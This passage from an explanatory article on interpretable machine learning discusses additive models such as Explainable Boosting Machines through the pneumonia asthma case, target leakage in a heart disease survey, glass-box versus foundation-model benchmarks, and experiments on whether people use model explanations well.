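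Caruana and colleagues use the second column, where the network scored 0.09 higher than logistic regression, to show how much accuracy a readable model can lose. That gap seems to reflect a problem with this particular logistic regression. It scored 0.829 with 800 training patients but only 0.774 with 1,601, perhaps because of how the program selected variables. The rules were as readable as anything in the study and scored within 0.012 of the network. On the larger dataset, the 1997 study measured the death rate among patients each model predicted would survive, and the rates for all eight models were within one percentage point of each other. The team therefore gave up very little accuracy when it rejected the network.

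Most of the new model's lead over logistic regression comes from the shapes of its curves. For logistic regression, medical experts had cut age and the other continuous variables into ranges. When Caruana and colleagues gave their own model the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01, out of a lead of 0.014. Adding terms for pairs of variables raised it by only 0.003.

### Training one variable at a time

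The current version of this model is the Explainable Boosting Machine, which belongs to the software package that Nori and colleagues describe. Training works as follows:

1. Divide the range of each continuous variable into bins, typically up to a few hundred. Each curve is then a table with one score per bin.
2. Fit a small tree to the model's current errors, using only the first variable. Multiply the tree's output by a small learning rate, such as 0.01, and add the result to that variable's table.
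3. Do the same for the second variable and each of the others, then start again with the first. Continue for up to several thousand rounds.
4. Rank all pairs of variables by how much of the remaining error they can explain. Add the best few, and train their tables in the same way.
5. Repeat the whole procedure on different random samples of the data and average the tables. The variation between samples gives error bars for each curve.
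6. Move any main effects out of the pair tables.

The low learning rate matters when variables are correlated. Take again the outcome 3x₁, where x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, and suppose that each step fits a straight line. With a learning rate of 1, the first step gives x₁ a slope of 3 and leaves nothing for x₂. With a rate of 0.01, x₁ gets a slope of 0.03, x₂ gets 0.0297, and so on until x₁ has about 1.51 and x₂ about 1.49, so the order in which the variables are fitted hardly affects the result. But each curve now shows only about half of the joint effect, so a reader could underestimate how much the shared information matters. The hepatitis variables 12 and 17 would probably split their effect similarly.

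Step 6 makes the curves unique, because part of a main effect could otherwise stay in a pair table. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019) gives an algorithm that subtracts the average of each row of a pair table from that row and adds it to the curve of the row's variable. It then does the same for the columns. If the two variables are correlated, subtracting the column averages can make the row averages nonzero again, so the algorithm repeats both steps until every average is zero.

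Here is an invented example with age and cancer, which are independent in this case:

| Patients | Share | Pair score before | Constant | Age | Cancer | Pair score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, no cancer | 0.4 | 0 | 0.15 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Younger, cancer | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Older, no cancer | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Older, cancer | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.20 |

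The last four entries in each row add up to the original pair score, so no prediction changes. Before this step, anyone who looked only at the cancer curve would have missed a difference of 0.25 between patients with and without cancer. The curves depend on the weights used in the averages. When those weights match the actual mix of patients, the final condition is hierarchical orthogonality on a grid, the same rule that TreeHFD imposes on a model after training.

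### One prediction as a sum

To make a prediction, the program looks up one score in each table and adds these scores to the constant. Consider an 86-year-old with asthma and a temperature of 41.6°C. Caruana and colleagues report a score of 0.35 for this age and at least 1 for a fever this high. They don't print the score for asthma, so this example uses an invented score of −0.30. It also assumes that the patient's other scores cancel out.

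| Term | Score |
|---|---|
| Constant (average risk of 10.9%) | −2.10 |
| Age 86 | +0.35 |
| Temperature 41.6°C | +1.00 |
| Asthma | −0.30 |
| All other terms | 0.00 |
| Total | −1.05 |

Log odds of −1.05 correspond to a 26% risk of death. This list comes with the curves, unlike a list of Shapley values, so a doctor can also see what the model would predict at a temperature of 40°C.

The same sum gets harder to take in when the model has more terms. Caruana and colleagues also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 variables and 4,456 terms. For one cancer patient, the model gave a 93% probability, compared with an average of 8.9%. The six largest terms, all for drugs the patient had received, add 1.54 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 4.7 (the paper says they triple). Going from 8.9% to 93% takes an increase of about 4.9 in log-odds. A doctor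 who reads only the top six terms therefore sees their exact contributions but misses about two thirds of the increase, which comes from the other 4,450 terms.

### What the curves exposed

As expected, the new pneumonia model showed the asthma pattern. Its graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain looked suspicious in the same way, since both lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also get earlier and more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it. Nobody in the original project had recognised either problem, even though it had readable models, so a readable model evidently doesn't guarantee that its readers will notice its faults.

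Other graphs revealed facts about the records. The heart rate curve shows high risk at both ends and nothing in between. When Caruana and colleagues checked, they found no recorded heart rates between 40 and 120, and a value of zero for 91% of patients. According to a note in the 1997 paper, the database used zero both for normal values and for missing ones. An analyst who treated those zeros as real heart rates would get a meaningless slope from logistic regression, while a flexible curve can give zero its own score.

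The age curve is flat up to 50, then rises and levels off in the late eighties, with small jumps at 67 and 86. The first jump might reflect retirement and a change of health insurance, and the second might mean that doctors treat the very old differently. Either could also be due to chance in the sample. Smooth splines, the traditional way to fit such curves, missed these details and predicted less accurately.

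### Editing a curve

A hospital can correct the asthma term by setting its score to zero or making it positive. For the 86-year-old above, a score of zero raises the predicted risk from 26% to 32%, and a score of +0.30 raises it to 39%. The data contain no asthma patients treated at home, so the right score has to come from medical knowledge.

This edit leaves the model's other curves unchanged. If the asthma variable were deleted and the model retrained, correlated variables such as wheezing and chronic lung disease would absorb some of asthma's apparent benefit, where the problem would be harder to notice. But the original training may already have divided part of the benefit among those variables, as it did with the duplicates, so an editor should also check their curves and any pairwise term that includes asthma.

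Caruana and colleagues say that removing a term doesn't bias the predictions, because every term averages zero over the patients. This is true of the scores but only roughly of the probabilities. If a term is +1 for half the patients and −1 for the rest, and each patient's other scores add up to −2.1, the average predicted risk is 14.6% with the term and 10.9% without it. After a large edit, the constant also needs adjusting.

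Test error can't show whether the edit was right. The asthma patients in the test set, like those in the training set, went to intensive care, so a correct edit will probably make the model look slightly worse on them. Someone who followed Breiman's rule of trusting the more accurate model would therefore choose the unedited model, which is dangerous.

### Would partial dependence have shown the same?

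Partial dependence did not exist when the team rejected the network, but today an analyst could compute it in seconds. If the network contained the asthma pattern, its average output would almost certainly be lower with asthma set to "yes" than with "no". Finding the asthma problem therefore did not require an additive model. For a model that is additive, partial dependence recovers the original curve up to a constant, if the analyst averages log odds rather than probabilities.

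The additive model's readability helps more with the team's other worry, about patterns nobody had thought of. The 56 graphs are the whole model, and a reader with enough time can check each one. A network's 46 partial dependence curves leave out its interactions. If a network lowered the predicted risk for young women and raised it for young men, the curves for age and sex might both look normal. Plotting one curve per patient instead of the average would show that a feature's effect varies, but not always why. The decompositions from the housing example could measure how much the curves miss, but only on average.

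An additive model can't represent an interaction between age and sex unless its training procedure selects that pair. If the data contain such an interaction and the procedure misses it, the model's predictions for young women will be too high or too low, and none of its graphs will show the error.

The network would also be harder to repair, because its response to asthma may differ from patient to patient. An analyst could correct the average by adding a fixed amount to the network's output for every patient with asthma, but that amount might be too large for some patients and too small for others.

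### When a curve is a causal effect

Caruana and colleagues warn that their curves describe correlations and would change if they added or removed variables. Under some conditions, though, a dependence curve does equal a causal effect. Zhao and Hastie (2021), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, start from the match between partial dependence and the formula for adjusting for confounders, Judea Pearl's "back-door adjustment". The curve is a causal effect if the model is close to the true relationship and the other variables meet two requirements:

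1. None of them is an effect of the variable of interest.
2. Together they block every "back-door path", which roughly means that they account for every common cause of that variable and the outcome.

Nobody can check these requirements from the data alone. Checking them requires a diagram of what causes what, based on knowledge of the subject. Adding variables isn't always safer, because adjusting for a common effect of two causes can create an association between them.

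When the requirements hold, the partial dependence curve can be very different from the raw pattern. In the Boston housing data, prices tend to be higher further from the city's employment centres. But the curve from Zhao and Hastie's random forest slopes downward with distance, because people pay more for a central location once crime, pollution and the other variables are held fixed.

The asthma term fails the first requirement because the model includes wheezing, breathing rate and blood oxygen, all of which asthma can affect. It may also fail the second. If doctors admitted people with asthma even when their pneumonia was mild, the asthma patients in the database would have been less ill when admitted, and the 46 variables might not fully capture that difference.

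But meeting both requirements would not have made the rule safe. Suppose that patients with asthma have an 8% risk of death in intensive care and 25% at home, while other patients have an 11% risk on an ordinary ward and 14% at home. Asthma could then reduce deaths under the hospitals' existing policy, because it gets people into intensive care. To know the effect of sending a patient home, the doctors would also need the 25% and the 14%, but the database contains only the 8% and the 11%, and adjusting for other variables can't supply the rest. Even a correct estimate of asthma's causal effect under that policy would not have shown which patients could safely go home, so the problem is not quite the usual one of mistaking correlation for causation.

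A randomised trial would answer the question, but Cooper and colleagues pointed out that sending severely ill patients home at random would be unethical. They proposed instead to randomise which doctors could consult the model. The 2005 dataset included patients treated at home, but of the 394 test patients for whom the network recommended home treatment, 132 had been in hospital, and nobody knows how they would have done at home.

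The age curve holds the other variables fixed, even though age affects many of them, such as kidney function and the number of other diseases. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) shows that partial dependence gives a "natural direct effect", which leaves out any effect that passes through other variables. To include this indirect effect, an analyst needs a causal model that predicts how the other variables would respond. In Zhao and Hastie's car data, Japanese cars go much further on a gallon than American ones, but most of the difference disappears when engine size and the other variables are held fixed. The direct effect would interest an engineer comparing similar cars, while the total effect is a better guide to national fuel use.

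Someone also has to make a causal judgement before deciding which curves to change. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* applies Explainable Boosting Machines to several public datasets, including one on heart disease, but not to patient care. For a model that predicts income, the paper's tuning procedure penalised differences between the shares of men and women predicted to earn more than $50,000. Sex fell from the fourth most important variable to the tenth, with almost no loss of accuracy. The paper did not apply this penalty to the heart disease model, because sex is medically relevant to the risk.

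## Heart disease screening: does a glass box predict less well?

The readable pneumonia model ranked patients about as well as the best black box. That result runs against Breiman's conclusion that "Simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors." He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and random forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. His forests made fewer errors than a single tree on each of ten public datasets. The error rate fell from 17.1% to 6.2% for handwritten digits, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% for diabetes.

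In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. She argues that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the data form a table of naturally meaningful variables. In her example, a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, but readable models helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting those mistakes improved the predictions significantly.

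Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that simple models can predict about as well as complex ones when a problem is noisy, meaning that two people with identical inputs can have different outcomes. Noise limits how well any model can do, so many different models come close to the limit, and some of them are probably simple. Complex networks do much better than simple models at recognising objects in images, which is not noisy in this sense because a picture of a chair always shows a chair.

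Breiman's results roughly fit this. The forest helped a great deal with digits, where the right answer is nearly always clear, and hardly at all with diabetes. But it also cut the error on a dataset of glass samples from 30.4% to 22.0%, so a high error rate doesn't guarantee that a simple model will predict as well. The argument also requires simple models that can approximate the complex ones. Rudin thinks Breiman considered only linear models and the decision trees of his day, while she includes additive models and trees optimised as a whole.

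### A survey that contained the answer

In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) compared ten models using the answers of 442,067 people interviewed in 2022 for a US telephone survey. Of these people, 5.7% said they had been diagnosed with a heart attack at some time. The reported AUC of published models for this survey is typically about 0.89.

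The audit's main question was how much of that comes from target leakage, meaning that some inputs are consequences of the outcome. Before fitting any model, Bin Tareaf and colleagues sorted the variables into tiers. The full set has 39. The main screening set has 37, leaving out a diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest CT scan. A third set also leaves out stroke, a fourth keeps only questions that the 2023 survey repeated, and the smallest keeps 15 variables that need no input from a doctor, such as age, weight and smoking.

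The models included logistic regression, random forests, three kinds of boosted trees (one of them CatBoost), a neural network and an Explainable Boosting Machine, the additive model from the pneumonia example. The other two, TabPFN v2 and TabICL, are tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on many other tables. Given a new table, they take the labelled rows as part of their input and use them to predict the labels of the other rows, without further training.

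Bin Tareaf and colleagues trained on 60% of the people, tuned on 20% and tested on the remaining 88,413, and repeated this for five random splits. These are average AUCs on the test data:

| Model | All 39 variables | 37 variables | 15 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8911 | 0.8405 | 0.8192 |
| Random forest | 0.8907 | 0.8407 | 0.8178 |
| Neural network | 0.8927 | 0.8432 | 0.8218 |
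| Explainable Boosting Machine | 0.8927 | 0.8430 | 0.8225 |
| CatBoost | 0.8933 | 0.8439 | 0.8224 |
| TabPFN v2 | 0.8905 | 0.8395 | 0.8188 |
| TabICL | 0.8933 | 0.8440 | 0.8222 |

With 37 variables, TabICL leads the Explainable Boosting Machine by 0.0010, which means it correctly ranks about 10 more of every 10,000 pairs of people.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues decided in advance that a difference of up to 0.005 would be too small to matter, even if it was real. They called the additive model non-inferior to another model if the data ruled out a shortfall larger than that. It was non-inferior to all nine competitors on every set of variables.

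With 37 variables, though, the best and worst of the ten models are only 0.0045 apart, which is less than the margin, and plain logistic regression is within 0.0035 of TabICL. We therefore learn less about additive models than about this survey, where curves and interactions barely improve on the predictions of a weighted sum.

The models differed much more in speed. The Explainable Boosting Machine scored all 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, because it only looks up scores in tables and adds them. TabICL took 1,153.8 seconds (about 19 minutes) on a graphics processor, because it predicts from a context of 265,240 training rows. That is 13 milliseconds per person, which would matter little to a clinic but could matter to a national programme that rescores everyone often. Bin Tareaf and colleagues ran TabICL with default settings, so a more careful setup would probably narrow the gap.

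### Why two variables mattered more than ten models

Removing the angina diagnosis and the CT scan lowered every model's AUC by 0.049 to 0.051, about eleven times the gap between the best and worst models. People who have had a heart attack have often been told that they have coronary heart disease, so the angina question partly measures the outcome itself.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 45% of people with a past heart attack answer yes to a question like this, and 4% of everyone else do. If we pick one person at random from each group, the chance that only the person with a past heart attack says yes is 0.45 × 0.96, or 43.2%. The chance that both give the same answer is 54.6%, and the AUC counts these ties as half. A model that used only this question would therefore have an AUC of 0.432 + 0.273 = 0.705.

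Every kind of model gains from a predictive yes-or-no variable because there is no curve to fit. Apart from interactions with other variables, a model can only add one amount for "yes" and another for "no", and logistic regression does that as well as a neural network. If the variable is removed, a more flexible model can't recover information that the other answers don't contain.

Other decisions about the data also affected AUC more than the choice of model did. Adding artificial heart attack cases to balance the two groups, a common practice in this field, lowered the additive model's AUC from 0.843 to 0.809. Weighting the test respondents to represent the US population raised every model's AUC by about 0.02.

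Some leakage probably remains even at 0.843. The 37 variables include general health, difficulty walking and the date of the last check-up, all of which a heart attack can change. Even the 15 variables include smoking status, and many people quit after a heart attack. The outcome is also in the past, and the phone survey excludes people who died of a heart attack. These figures therefore don't measure how well a model would predict future heart attacks.

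### What an importance ranking can catch

An importance ranking can prompt someone to look for a leak. If a diagnosis of angina ranked near the top, a doctor would probably ask whether it was made before or after the heart attack, which the ranking doesn't show. Age is also a strong predictor of heart attacks, for legitimate reasons, so importance alone doesn't distinguish a leak from a valid predictor. Bin Tareaf and colleagues sorted the variables by what they mean, which a person can do before training anything.

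The drop of 0.05 is itself a measure of the two variables' joint importance, found by refitting with both removed at once. Unlike the models of the hepatitis and Boston housing data, these ten give the pair almost exactly the same importance.

A ranking of variables by importance can also misrepresent the model. Bin Tareaf and colleagues applied two post hoc methods to the Explainable Boosting Machine, whose importances they could calculate exactly. With 500 samples, KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, put about 93% of pairs of variables in the right order. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a black box's predictions near one case, ordered about 81% correctly, and only about six of its top ten variables were in the true top ten. Some of the mismatch may reflect different definitions of importance, but an auditor who relied on LIME could miss a leak.

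Being able to read the model was less of an advantage for fixing a fault. At a threshold meant to detect 85% of past heart attacks, the additive model detected 89% of men's but 75% of women's. Setting all its terms for sex to zero reduced the average gap from 13 percentage points to 4, and a separate adjustment for each sex reduced it to 1. But boosted trees started with the same gap, and using a different threshold for each sex also reduced theirs to 1.

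### Where readable models fall behind

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) covers far more data. It compares sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets, a count of methods that includes four twice, once for regression and once for classification. On the 137 regression datasets, the Explainable Boosting Machine ranked first, followed by a group that included symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. Linear models ranked near the bottom. On the 79 binary classification datasets, the results of most methods overlapped so much that there was no clear order.

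The study included no black boxes, so it can't show that readable models match their accuracy. But it suggests that how much accuracy an analyst loses by using a readable model for regression depends heavily on which one they pick. It also counts against part of Rudin's reply, in which she sees a very large difference between ordinary decision trees and optimised ones. Billa and colleagues found that the optimised trees were much smaller than the ordinary ones but, if anything, slightly less accurate.

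Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, did include black boxes. They report macro F1, a score between 0 and 1 that rewards a model for finding the members of each class without false alarms, and gives rare classes as much weight as common ones. Six of their seven datasets are shown here:

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Boosted trees | XNNTab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
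| Credit risk | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 | 0.700 |
| Income | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.815 | 0.795 |
| Customers leaving | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.750 | 0.752 |
| Gestures | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 | 0.634 |
| Cars | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.974 | 0.955 |
| Forest cover | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 | 0.878 |

Logistic regression performs very poorly on the last three datasets, which have more than two classes. For cars and forest cover, the boosted trees are nearly always right, so the data contain little noise and Rudin's argument doesn't apply. The gesture results are harder to reconcile with that argument, since even the best model scores only about 0.64 and both simple models score far lower. Elhadri and colleagues didn't test an additive model, which might have done better than either simple model.

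Their own model, XNNTab, is a neural network whose prediction is a weighted sum of learned features, each described by a short rule. It predicts nearly as well as the black boxes but is only partly readable. A forest-cover prediction uses 115 features on average. In the examples they print for the income data, each rule covers between 24% and 82% of the cases that strongly activate its feature.

*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) contains the most direct comparison of additive models with current foundation models. The first four rows give average accuracy on collections of classification datasets. The last row gives typical regression error as a fraction of the outcome's standard deviation, so lower is better. TICL³ is the paper's own method, described below.

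| Collection | Explainable Boosting Machine | CatBoost | TabICLv2 | TICL³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 (69 datasets) | 84.0% | 84.9% | 87.2% | 85.6% |
| TabArena-Lite (38) | 86.5% | 86.6% | 88.0% | 87.7% |
| TALENT (181) | 77.9% | 79.9% | 83.0% | 81.7% |
| BeyondArena (98) | 82.5% | 82.4% | 83.9% | 83.3% |
| TALENT regression (119) | 0.601 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.515 |

On average across all the classification datasets, the additive model is about 1 percentage point behind CatBoost and 3.5 behind TabICLv2, a newer version of TabICL. Eisenberg and colleagues used at most 1,600 training rows per classification dataset, and small samples probably favour a network already trained on other tables. TabICL had no lead on the heart survey, which had 265,240 training rows. Rudin wrote in 2025 that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems. That fits the survey result but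 is hard to reconcile with these averages, unless nearly all of the network's lead comes from datasets with little noise.

Results from TabArena, an actively maintained benchmark, support the same conclusion. In *Lost in Aggregation*, Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues (2026) analysed its results for 27 models on 51 datasets. Nine models clearly won on at least one dataset each, and six of them were foundation models. The Explainable Boosting Machine was not one of the nine, although it may have tied for first on some datasets.

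Additive models can predict better if they include more terms. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) presents one that uses every pair of variables. On 300 datasets, it ranked 11th of 29 models in regression and 7th of 32 in classification, without tuning. But with 50 variables, such a model has 1,225 surfaces to inspect, one for each pair. *BAM* (Koike, 2026) argues that even the surfaces in an Explainable Boosting Machine are often too irregular for anyone to check against what they know. Koike restricts each surface to a simple bell shape and reports accuracy comparable to standard additive models on six datasets.

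Dimitriadis and colleagues also tested the models on cases unlike the training data by removing a connected region of cases from each training set and testing on that region. On 18 of 22 datasets, their additive model lost less accuracy than boosted trees did. The median advantage was 0.12 in the share of variance explained. They chose most of the regions so that a method that predicts from the nearest training cases would do poorly, which may have put trees at a particular disadvantage. Still, a test on ordinary held-out data would have missed the additive model's advantage.

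There is therefore good evidence that glass-box models predict as well as black-box models on large tables of meaningful variables with a noisy yes-or-no outcome, such as the heart survey and the pneumonia records. They also match boosted trees on average in two of the four classification collections. Parity has not been established for regression, for small samples when a foundation model is available, or for problems with many classes and little noise. Nobody in this dispute claims that a short sum of curves would do as well on images or raw text.

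These are averages, so an analyst with a new dataset still has to fit both kinds of model. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes Rudin's proposal that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives without proving that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. The black boxes would clearly fail that test on the heart survey, but on a small tabular dataset where the foundation model leads by three points, the result would depend on what counts as "similar".

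### Foundation models that are readable by design

Some researchers are trying to make a foundation model's predictions readable without losing its accuracy. GAMformer, from 2024, produces the curves of an additive model in a single pass, without training on the new table. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) instead explains a prediction with the training cases that contributed most to it. A doctor could compare a patient with those cases, but would not learn which variables mattered.

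TICL³, the method of Eisenberg and colleagues, does give each variable a contribution. For classification, it works as follows:

1. TabICLv2 predicts the class probabilities of every training case without seeing that case's own label.
2. One linear model, shared by all cases, learns to imitate these predictions.
3. For a new case, the method finds the 400 training cases that TabICLv2 represents most similarly.
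4. A second linear model learns to correct the first one's errors on those 400 cases.
5. The sum of the two linear models makes the prediction. Each variable's contribution is its combined weight times its distance from the average.

The resulting model is 1.1 percentage points less accurate than TabICLv2 on average, and it beats CatBoost in 266 of 386 comparisons. The contributions add up exactly to the difference between its score and a baseline.

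But the weights describe only the last step. A variable can have a weight of zero and still affect the prediction, because changing it may change which 400 cases the method selects. Each new case also gets its own weights, so there is no set of curves to read in advance, as there was for pneumonia. A faster version, which blends linear models fitted beforehand, gave every variable a contribution of zero for 44% of the real cases tested, so its formula was readable but did not explain those predictions.

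Eisenberg and colleagues also ran four simulations in which they knew which variables determined each case's label, and scored how well each method identified those variables, with 1 as a perfect score. TICL³ averaged 0.54, better than the other readable models. LIME, applied to the unmodified TabICLv2, averaged 0.71, and the three other post hoc methods also beat TICL³ on every task. Eisenberg and colleagues list the post hoc results only for reference, because post hoc scores don't determine any prediction. But they also suggest that the contributions assigned to variables could help biologists find risk genes. That use depends on identifying the right variables, which the post hoc methods did better in these simulations.

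## Apartment prices: do people judge better when they can see the model?

A readable model is often almost as accurate as a black box, but that is a reason to choose it only if people can use what they read. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether they can in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices on New York's Upper West Side with help from a model.

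### One model, presented in four ways

Participants saw eight features of each apartment, including bedrooms, bathrooms, floor area and distance from the subway. One version of the model used only two of them:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The predicted price of an apartment with one bathroom and 788 square feet is therefore $878,000. The other version kept these weights and added weights for the remaining six features. Both versions explained 82% of the variance in prices. Participants saw predictions rounded to the nearest $100,000, and after rounding the two versions differed on only one apartment.

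Some participants saw the model's weights, while others saw only which features it used and what it predicted. The weights fully describe how the prediction depends on each feature, though they are a less direct guide to how important each feature is.

Two versions, each shown or hidden, made four groups, and a fifth group had no model. The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 per group. They practised on ten apartments and learned the real prices. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, those with a model did three things:

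1. They guessed what the model would predict.
2. They saw its prediction.
3. They estimated the real price.

The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a bad prediction. One had one bedroom and two bathrooms and had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model priced it at $1.19 million. The other was an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, which both versions of the model priced at $1.5 million.

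### Predicting, following and correcting the model

People who saw the two-feature model were much better than the other groups at guessing the model's predictions, by roughly 0.9 standard deviations. People who saw the eight-feature model were the worst, worse even than those who saw no weights. Both groups had a formula that gives the exact answer, but using it takes eight multiplications for the larger model and only two for the smaller one.

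For the ten ordinary apartments, all four groups with a model did better than the group without one. They would have done better still by copying the model, because their changes to its predictions reduced accuracy on average. People who saw the two-feature model followed it no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model. They reported more confidence in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference did not appear again in the second experiment.

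The most surprising result was that people who saw the model's weights stayed closer to its inflated price for the invented apartment than people who didn't. Advocates of readable models would expect the opposite. The published statistics imply an average difference of about $37,000, or a fifth of a standard deviation, so the harm was small.

The evidence from the two-bathroom apartment is harder to interpret. People who saw the weights made estimates further from the true price, but not significantly closer to the model's price. If an estimate lies between the two prices, moving it away from one moves it the same distance towards the other, so the discrepancy must come from estimates outside that range, unless one of the figures is wrong.

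The other three experiments varied the procedure:

| Experiment | Participants | Main change | Effect of seeing the weights on correcting the three-bathroom price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before meeting the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people saw a warning about unusual layouts | Worse without the warning, no significant difference with it |

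The third experiment also measured how far people moved from their first estimate towards the model's prediction. Someone who changes their estimate from $800,000 to $900,000 after seeing a prediction of $1 million has moved halfway. By this measure too, people who saw the two-feature model followed it no more than people with the hidden eight-feature model followed theirs.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload. People who are busy with the weights may not notice that an apartment has more bathrooms than bedrooms. This explanation fits the third experiment, in which people had already looked at each apartment without the model, and the fourth, in which a warning pointed out the odd layout. But the warning also included a request to take the layout into account, so the fourth experiment is better evidence of how to remove the harm than of what caused it. Another possible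 cause is that seeing the arithmetic made a bad price look justified.

### Data scientists and planted faults

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave eleven data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. Six had the curves of an additive model, and five had plots of Shapley values for boosted trees. Kaur and colleagues had planted faults in the data and asked questions designed to reveal these and other common problems.

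For example, the researchers changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, as a careless analyst might do with missing values. This put a sharp spike in the age curve. Only four of the eleven participants expressed suspicion about it. One wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it," and decided it made sense. Only one person noticed that three job categories were the same category under different names. On average, participants identified about two and a half of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

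Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Those with additive models read the plots more accurately and with less mental effort than those with Shapley values. But only 1.9% of all participants could accurately say what the score on a dependence plot meant, and nearly half didn't understand it at all.

Some participants saw plots with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it just as ready for use. About two thirds of all participants leaned towards deploying the model.

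Everyone in both studies had explanations, so we can't tell from the results whether people would have done better or worse without them. The results do show that people can miss a visible fault. The pneumonia researchers learned something from their strange heart rate curve because they went back to the records to find its cause.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, ran a test much like the apartment experiments, but with an additive model. Their 280 participants forecast hourly bicycle rentals, and about half of them saw the model's curves. Among those who had to choose whether to use the model, 64% of the people who saw the curves used it, compared with 60% of those who did not. Letting people adjust its forecasts by up to 50 bicycles had a much larger effect, raising the share from 51% to 74%.

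People who saw the curves also made slightly smaller errors, but the difference was not statistically significant. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting an effect this small would take 1,289 participants. They add that people saw the curves only once, before they knew they would have to choose, and may not have studied them.

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested another kind of readable model. A concept bottleneck model first detects features that people can recognise, such as a striped chest on a bird, and then predicts from a weighted sum of them. The 705 participants either judged whether emails were fraudulent or told apart two species of sparrow. Some saw only the model's answer, and others also saw which of six features it had detected. A third group could change those features to see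 how the answer depended on them.

| Task | Answer or forecast only | With curves or features shown | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle forecasts, average error | 115.9 | 108.8 | No |
| Emails, accuracy | 81% | 83% | No |
| Emails the model got wrong, accuracy | 55% | 68% | Yes |
| Sparrows, accuracy | 79% | 82% | No |

The third row contradicts the apartment result, because here people corrected the model's mistakes better when they could see more of it. Perhaps a short list of features prompted them to reread the email, while the weights distracted people from the apartment. But the email result only just reached significance, and the sparrow study found no significant difference of this kind.

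About a third of the people who could change the features never did. In the sparrow study, those who did reached 86% accuracy, significantly above the 79% accuracy of people who saw only the answer. The people who changed features may have been more careful to begin with, although leaving out the inactive participants made no difference in the email study.

In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained an additive model of bicycle demand on too little data, which produced implausible curves, such as higher demand in strong winds. All 42 participants saw the curves and practised on 16 cases with feedback. Their average error was then 99 bicycles, compared with 121 for the model. They also located the model's weak regions 33% of the time, compared with 17% expected from guessing. These results are encouraging, but the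 study had no comparison group that worked without seeing the model, so the feedback or common sense about cycling may explain them.

### Available information and used information

None of this refutes Bastian and Rabitz's claim that importance and dependence are sufficient, because their claim is about available information, meaning what an ideal reader could extract. Readers' decisions are the only evidence of used information, which is what they actually extract.

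Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, define both precisely. Their ideal decision-maker knows exactly how every piece of information relates to the right answer and always makes the best choice. The information available in an explanation is how much it raises this decision-maker's average score above what base rates alone allow. The information that people use is how much the explanation raises their own average score. Researchers can measure this by giving the explanation to a random half of the participants.

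Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from a case's inputs and the model's prediction can't help an ideal decision-maker who already has both, because it contains no new information about the case. It can therefore help real people only by making up for their limits, for example by making them notice something they had overlooked. Because of those same limits, it can also hurt by distracting them. The proof doesn't cover someone who wants to learn about the model itself, since nobody can work out a model's weights from one case and its prediction.

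Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that influenced the model's prediction raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting words at random raised it by 7. Much of the benefit may therefore not have come from the information in the highlights. They also cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of decisions made with AI help, about half of which provided explanations. The explanations did not significantly improve the decisions.

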